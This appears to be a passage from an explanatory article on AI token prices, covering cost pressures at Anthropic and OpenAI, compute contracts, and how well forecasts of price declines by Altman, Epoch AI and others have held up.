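Algorithmic progress can probably continue for some years, but it needs new ideas. A company that has moved from 16-bit to 4-bit numbers cannot reduce precision much further. Gundlach and colleagues still saw room for improvement in 2025, since the cost per parameter had fallen relatively little for the strongest models. They also pointed to designs that generate several tokens at once, which would remove the main reason output is so expensive.

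Scarce chips or electricity could push costs up. In a mild example, Anthropic's compute costs rose 77% in the third quarter while its revenue rose 47%, and short-term compute capacity helped turn a profit into a loss. A provider in that position can raise prices, ration use or accept a lower margin.

Long contracts could raise or lower prices. Anthropic has committed to about $800 billion of computing, while its customers can leave at any time. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, sees this mismatch as a threat to the company's margins. Strauss and O'Reilly compare Anthropic to an airline that pays for its aircraft whether or not the seats are full. An airline with empty seats usually cuts fares, so weak demand could push token prices down for a time, even below full cost.

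Pressure to make a profit pushes prices up. OpenAI's July projections included $856 billion of spending on computing, up from a target of $600 billion in February, and $278 billion of cash burn, according to *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (Stan, 2026). If OpenAI raised prices 2.6-fold to break even, customers would notice at once, but the setback would be temporary if costs kept falling. If they fell 13-fold a year, the price of a given capability would return to its old level in four or five months. If they fell fivefold a year, it would take about seven months.

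### The record of price forecasts

The best-known forecasts extrapolate past trends, and their accuracy depends on which price is used to check them. Sam Altman's tenfold-a-year rule, from February 2025, implied a 32-fold fall in prices over the next 18 months. Studies of the cheapest model at a given score found annual falls of 5- to 13-fold, or 11- to 47-fold over 18 months, although part of their data predates his essay. The rule failed badly for the whole price list, for which Zhu's index implies only about a twofold fall over the same period.

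Epoch AI's fastest price trend, a 900-fold fall per year, did not continue. It started from $0.12 per million tokens in December 2024 and would have reached about $0.00013 a year later. In March 2026, the cheapest of the 318 models in Du's survey cost $0.01, roughly 75 times as much. Epoch AI had warned that its fastest trends might not last.

In 2025, Gundlach and colleagues observed that the overall price decline seemed to be slowing towards the lower rate for open models. Zhu's index, which was flat in early 2026, is consistent with this, but OpenAI then cut Luna's price by 80% in a single day. Even a forecast with the right average rate would have done little to help a buyer choose which month to sign a contract.
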